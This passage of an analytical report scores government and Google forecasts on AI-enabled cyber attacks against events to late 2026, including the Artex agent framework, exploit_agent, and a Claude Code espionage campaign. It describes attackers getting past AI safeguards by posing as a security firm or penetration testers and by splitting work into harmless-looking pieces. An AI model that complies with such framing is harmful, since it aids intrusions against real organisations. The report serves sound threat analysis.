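Horne also said there was "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, so it has no agreed probability. His evidence came mostly from software makers, some of which were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The surge in fixes shows that AI is good at finding flaws, but it is weaker evidence about attackers, because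 most of the people finding the flaws were trying to fix them.

The NCSC had meanwhile become more cautious about defence. It still believed that the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders, who can monitor and change their own systems. But it wrote that this advantage was "not a given" and required investment, whereas in 2024 it had simply expected AI to help defenders more. The government had some evidence that AI could help defenders. A four-week trial called Project DROMOS, later extended to live government networks, found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. The government also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents to detect and block attacks.

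A month later the tone was more urgent. In a December 2026 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC wrote that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### American and allied warnings

In May 2024 the FBI's San Francisco office warned that criminals were using AI for phishing and for scams with cloned voices and video. Its main point, close to the NCSC's four months earlier, was that AI improved schemes criminals already used and made attacks faster, more automated and larger in scale. Its advice included distrusting urgent requests for money and turning on multi-factor authentication. The warning described what criminals were doing at the time and gave no period or probabilities, so readers can check its accuracy but can't score it as a forecast.

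The Director of National Intelligence's Annual Threat Assessment is closer in form to the NCSC's work, but it covers every kind of threat to the United States and gives AI-enabled hacking little space. The 2025 edition treated China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. It judged that the Chinese military "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks. It did not estimate how much the models would help or by when, two questions the NCSC tried to answer.

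American intelligence analysts use a somewhat different probability scale from British ones. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45% on the American scale and about 25% to 35% on the British, so the word can indicate noticeably different odds in two assessments.

The Five Eyes alert of June 2026 was the boldest on timing. The alliance said that AI would fundamentally transform both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Unlike the FBI's warning, this is clearly a prediction, but the quoted lines do not give a probability or specify what would count as a transformation. If attackers began to use much better tools but most break-ins still began with a stolen password, agencies could reasonably claim to have been right and critics could reasonably disagree.

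The alert from the alliance, which includes Britain, is consistent with the NCSC's later forecast to 2028. Capabilities could change within months but take another two years to affect hospitals or power companies. The warning of "months" gives executives a reason to start updating systems now, while the NCSC's stated probability of a ransomware attack by 2028 lets outsiders check later whether its judgement was sound.

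## Where Google and the agencies agree and differ

### New attacks or familiar ones done faster

For most of this period, Google and the NCSC have both said that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster, although Google has also announced an "era of autonomous attacks". Artex is a good test of the claim because Google, the NCSC and the FBI have all written about it.

Artex is an agentic offensive framework that a developer known as Autumn-27 released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the software runs hacking tools against many targets at once, reads the results and chooses the next step. It relies on outside AI models. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an FBI alert of 13 November, which lists Claude, GPT and several Chinese models among the options. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were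 cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when users presented the work as penetration testing. Gemini is not on the FBI's list, so Google probably learned about Artex more from Mandiant's investigations than from prompts to Gemini.

Attackers adopted Artex within weeks. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes two campaigns by Chinese groups. Microsoft found that one group, Storm-0940, used Artex when it compromised the IT supplier ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers, and in several attacks they gained privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike linked Artex to a second group, Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. The FBI also connected the tool to thefts from South Korean financial institutions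 that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October, but this had little effect. By late November, researchers had counted 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, including 7,596 that first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

The NCSC's main public response to these attacks was *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of 24 November. In it the agency reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention. Whitehouse (2026) quotes the main findings in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the newsletter of the NCSC's chief technology officer. The agents tried to find and exploit weaknesses across an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some services went down, and in other cases the attackers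 got a foothold in the network. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the agents used common tools.

The NCSC also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", despite its statement that the tools provide no new capability. Both statements can be true if the uplift comes from how the agents use the tools. According to Martin, the NCSC thought the frameworks worked faster than unaided human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run.

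Google called the Artex attacks "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" in the summary of its 30 October post. It meant that the attacks were new mostly in their speed, although its wording sounds more dramatic than the NCSC's account. The US agency CISA similarly said that attackers were using the same tactics on the same vulnerabilities, only faster and against more organisations.

The agreement is fairly strong evidence, though the sources are not fully independent. The FBI's alert cites published research, and its figure of under three hours matches one that Microsoft had released in October. The NCSC relied at least partly on a different kind of evidence, reports from organisations that attackers had hit. A more serious problem is that the frameworks are easy to detect. An attacker who used AI to invent a method that was harder to detect would be less likely to appear in anyone's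 reports, so the evidence is better for showing that familiar attacks have become faster than for ruling out new ones.

Speed can also change which weaknesses matter. The NCSC wrote that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs might once have gone unnoticed for years, but that an attacker could now find it in minutes. The FBI thought Artex was especially good at attacking neglected systems, such as supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps. In its later warning, it said that AI-enabled attacks link several small configuration mistakes together until the attacker has administrative control. Few human attackers would have had the patience to look for all of these mistakes at hundreds of organisations, even though each one may be familiar.

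### Who gains

In its 2024 table, the NCSC rated novices' gains from AI as the largest in several activities, relative to a low starting point. In 2025 it expected AI to improve zero-day discovery for skilled groups able to build or adapt models. GTIG reported in May 2026 that criminals had a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI, which might suggest that these gains had spread further than the NCSC expected.

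The case can't show that, because measuring uplift would require knowing what the same criminals could have done without AI. They belonged to well-known groups, so they may have been the kind of skilled attackers the NCSC had in mind. GTIG also did not establish which model they used or whether they had adapted it. If they used an ordinary commercial model without adapting it, the NCSC's emphasis on building and adapting models would look somewhat misplaced. Even then, a single exploit would not show how often such groups find zero-days.

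Artex provides more evidence about ordinary attacks. The FBI said it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets, and Matthews reports a similar warning from Google about criminals with limited skills. But the FBI and Google were describing what the tools make possible. The FBI did not say novices were behind either of the two campaigns it singled out, and Microsoft attributed one of them, the ConnectWise compromise, to a group aligned with the Chinese state.

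The named cases are better evidence that established groups became able to attack more targets. Vapor Panda planted malware at nine of its targets, fewer than 5%. That might not have justified the effort if people had done all the work, but it may be enough for a group using cheap agents. The 2024 table doesn't fully capture this gain because it estimated improvement in each activity, not how many attacks a group could run at once.

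Whitehouse wrote in his newsletter of 21 November that the activity was low in sophistication but high in volume and pace. Simple attacks don't imply novice attackers, because skilled attackers have no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. In an earlier post about the discovery of new flaws, quoted by The Record, he had said the danger lay in AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Both statements could be right if novices can run a framework against familiar weaknesses but still struggle to find new ones.

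The evidence shows that capable groups gained, and it gives good reason to expect novices to gain, but neither Google nor the agencies have published data comparing the two, so it is still unclear which gains more. A useful study would compare particular groups' targets and success rates before and after they adopted a framework.

Officials have also become less confident that AI will help defenders more than attackers. By November 2026 David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, thought AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The annual review's view that defenders keep a structural advantage is compatible with this, because that advantage may take longer to appear.

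### How much runs without a human

In May 2025 the NCSC said "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely" in the period to 2027. GTIG's discovery of exploit_agent in November 2026 cast doubt on that judgement, but the strongest earlier challenge came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and gave it the work in small pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign, such as approving the move from research to exploitation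 and deciding what data to take.

Outside researchers had doubts. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised GTIG's malware samples that month, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. He also expected existing security products to catch the open-source tools the hackers had used. Anthropic corrected its first announcement, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the real pace was often several per second. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, and considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

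The figure of 80% to 90% is a share of the hands-on work, and people can still make the most important decisions when a machine does most of that work. In this case, the hackers chose the targets and built the system around Claude. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it shows that an attack could be mostly automated by late 2025, but the attacks the NCSC had called unlikely were fully automated ones.

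Whether anyone has since carried out such an attack depends on what the NCSC meant by "fully". Khandelwal reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented by December 2026. If choosing a target counts as human involvement, hardly any deliberate attack could be fully automated. Otherwise, an Artex run that reached its goal without further help would qualify. The FBI said Artex needs "minimal human interaction" after someone sets the objective, so such a run is plausible, but the FBI did not document one from start to finish.

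The main difficulty with exploit_agent is whether to call it "end-to-end". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) is a careful headline, because GTIG established that AI turned flaws into working attacks but not that it ran the later steps alone. The NCSC reported a similar mix in its November post, with agents continuing the work inside some networks and people taking over in others.

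An attack would also have to be "advanced". Whitehouse wrote in mid-November that the flaws the frameworks were finding were "low sophistication and well understood". If "advanced" refers to technique, most of the autumn's attacks would not qualify, even if they had been fully automated. If it refers to the target or the effect, the ConnectWise compromise is a much better candidate, since the attackers used one supplier to reach its customers.

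News reports often dropped these qualifications. The Next Web's *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure* (2026) reported that the tools "automate every step", from the first scan to the theft of data. In its notice, the FBI made the weaker claim that attackers were using AI to "streamline multiple phases" of their intrusions, and called the attacks "largely automated".

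The NCSC's judgement still held in early December 2026, though only narrowly, if it refers strictly to attacks with no human involvement. If it also covers attacks in which a person sets the goal and approves a few steps, Anthropic's case had proved it wrong within six months. The strict reading fits the original text better, because the NCSC separately expected attackers to automate parts of their work.

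### How soon

The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 gave a timescale of months rather than years. On 3 November, British officials still knew of no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws, but three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September.

The two statements were probably about different things, so the second need not be a reversal of the first. On 3 November the officials were comparing exploitation with the number of newly discovered flaws. The attacks in the later post used familiar weaknesses, many of them unrelated to those discoveries. AI-assisted attacks could therefore have been rising since September while most of the new flaws went unexploited. GTIG's count of exploited zero-days, which doubled in August, suggests that exploitation of new flaws also increased somewhat, but the count is still small compared with the number of flaws that software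 makers were fixing.

The NCSC gave no figures for the "marked rise", so its size is unknown. Part of the rise may reflect better detection. Artex sometimes leaves its own name in the traffic it sends, whereas an attacker who asks a chatbot for help leaves no such label on the victim's network. After Microsoft, Google and others published on Artex in October, more organisations would have known what to look for. But better detection is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the tool came out only in July and several companies documented large campaigns within three months.

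The NCSC's December post, in which Peter Haigh writes about a "step change", differs in both tone and subject from the November post, which describes "familiar weaknesses". Haigh was writing about what the leading models can do, while the November post was about what attackers had done, mostly with cheap open models. A jump in the abilities of the best models is a reason to expect worse attacks later, but it is not evidence that they have already happened.

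The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December. US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI, a usage that *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) traces to an executive order. The FBI said that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It listed 102 internet addresses linked to the activity and advised organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, because human responders may be too slow.

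The FBI named no victims and gave no count. CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks in the United States, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The American warnings support the NCSC's claim that such attacks had become common by autumn, but they do not show how much damage the attacks did.

Google described the change slightly before the agencies did, reporting in September that some attackers were moving from simple prompts to agents. The FBI issued its first Artex alert two months later. The NCSC had already forecast in May 2025 that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Google's reports contain few dated predictions, so the table below covers only government forecasts, as they stood in early December 2026.

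| Forecast | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Undecided | No published figures isolate AI's share, and the "marked rise" came after the period ended |
| January 2024: AI will give highly capable states "minimal" help with lateral movement over two years | Overtaken, if Anthropic's account is right | Anthropic reported that Claude did much of this work for a state-backed group in 2025 |
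| May 2025: AI will "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027 | Borne out | exploit_agent did this, and attackers probably used AI-built exploits within days of the PaperCut disclosure |
| May 2025: AI is "highly likely" to improve zero-day discovery by skilled attackers | Undecided | GTIG found one probable case, and the criminals' skill is unknown |
| May 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely" to 2027 | Undecided | No documented case clearly meets all the conditions, and the period may have a year left |
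| June 2026: AI will transform cyber attack and defence within "months" | Undecided | Attacks became faster within months, but the quoted warning did not define a transformation |
| November 2026: a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in UK incidents in the coming months | Undecided | The NCSC has reported a rise but no figures |
| November 2026: AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Undecided | The period has only just begun |
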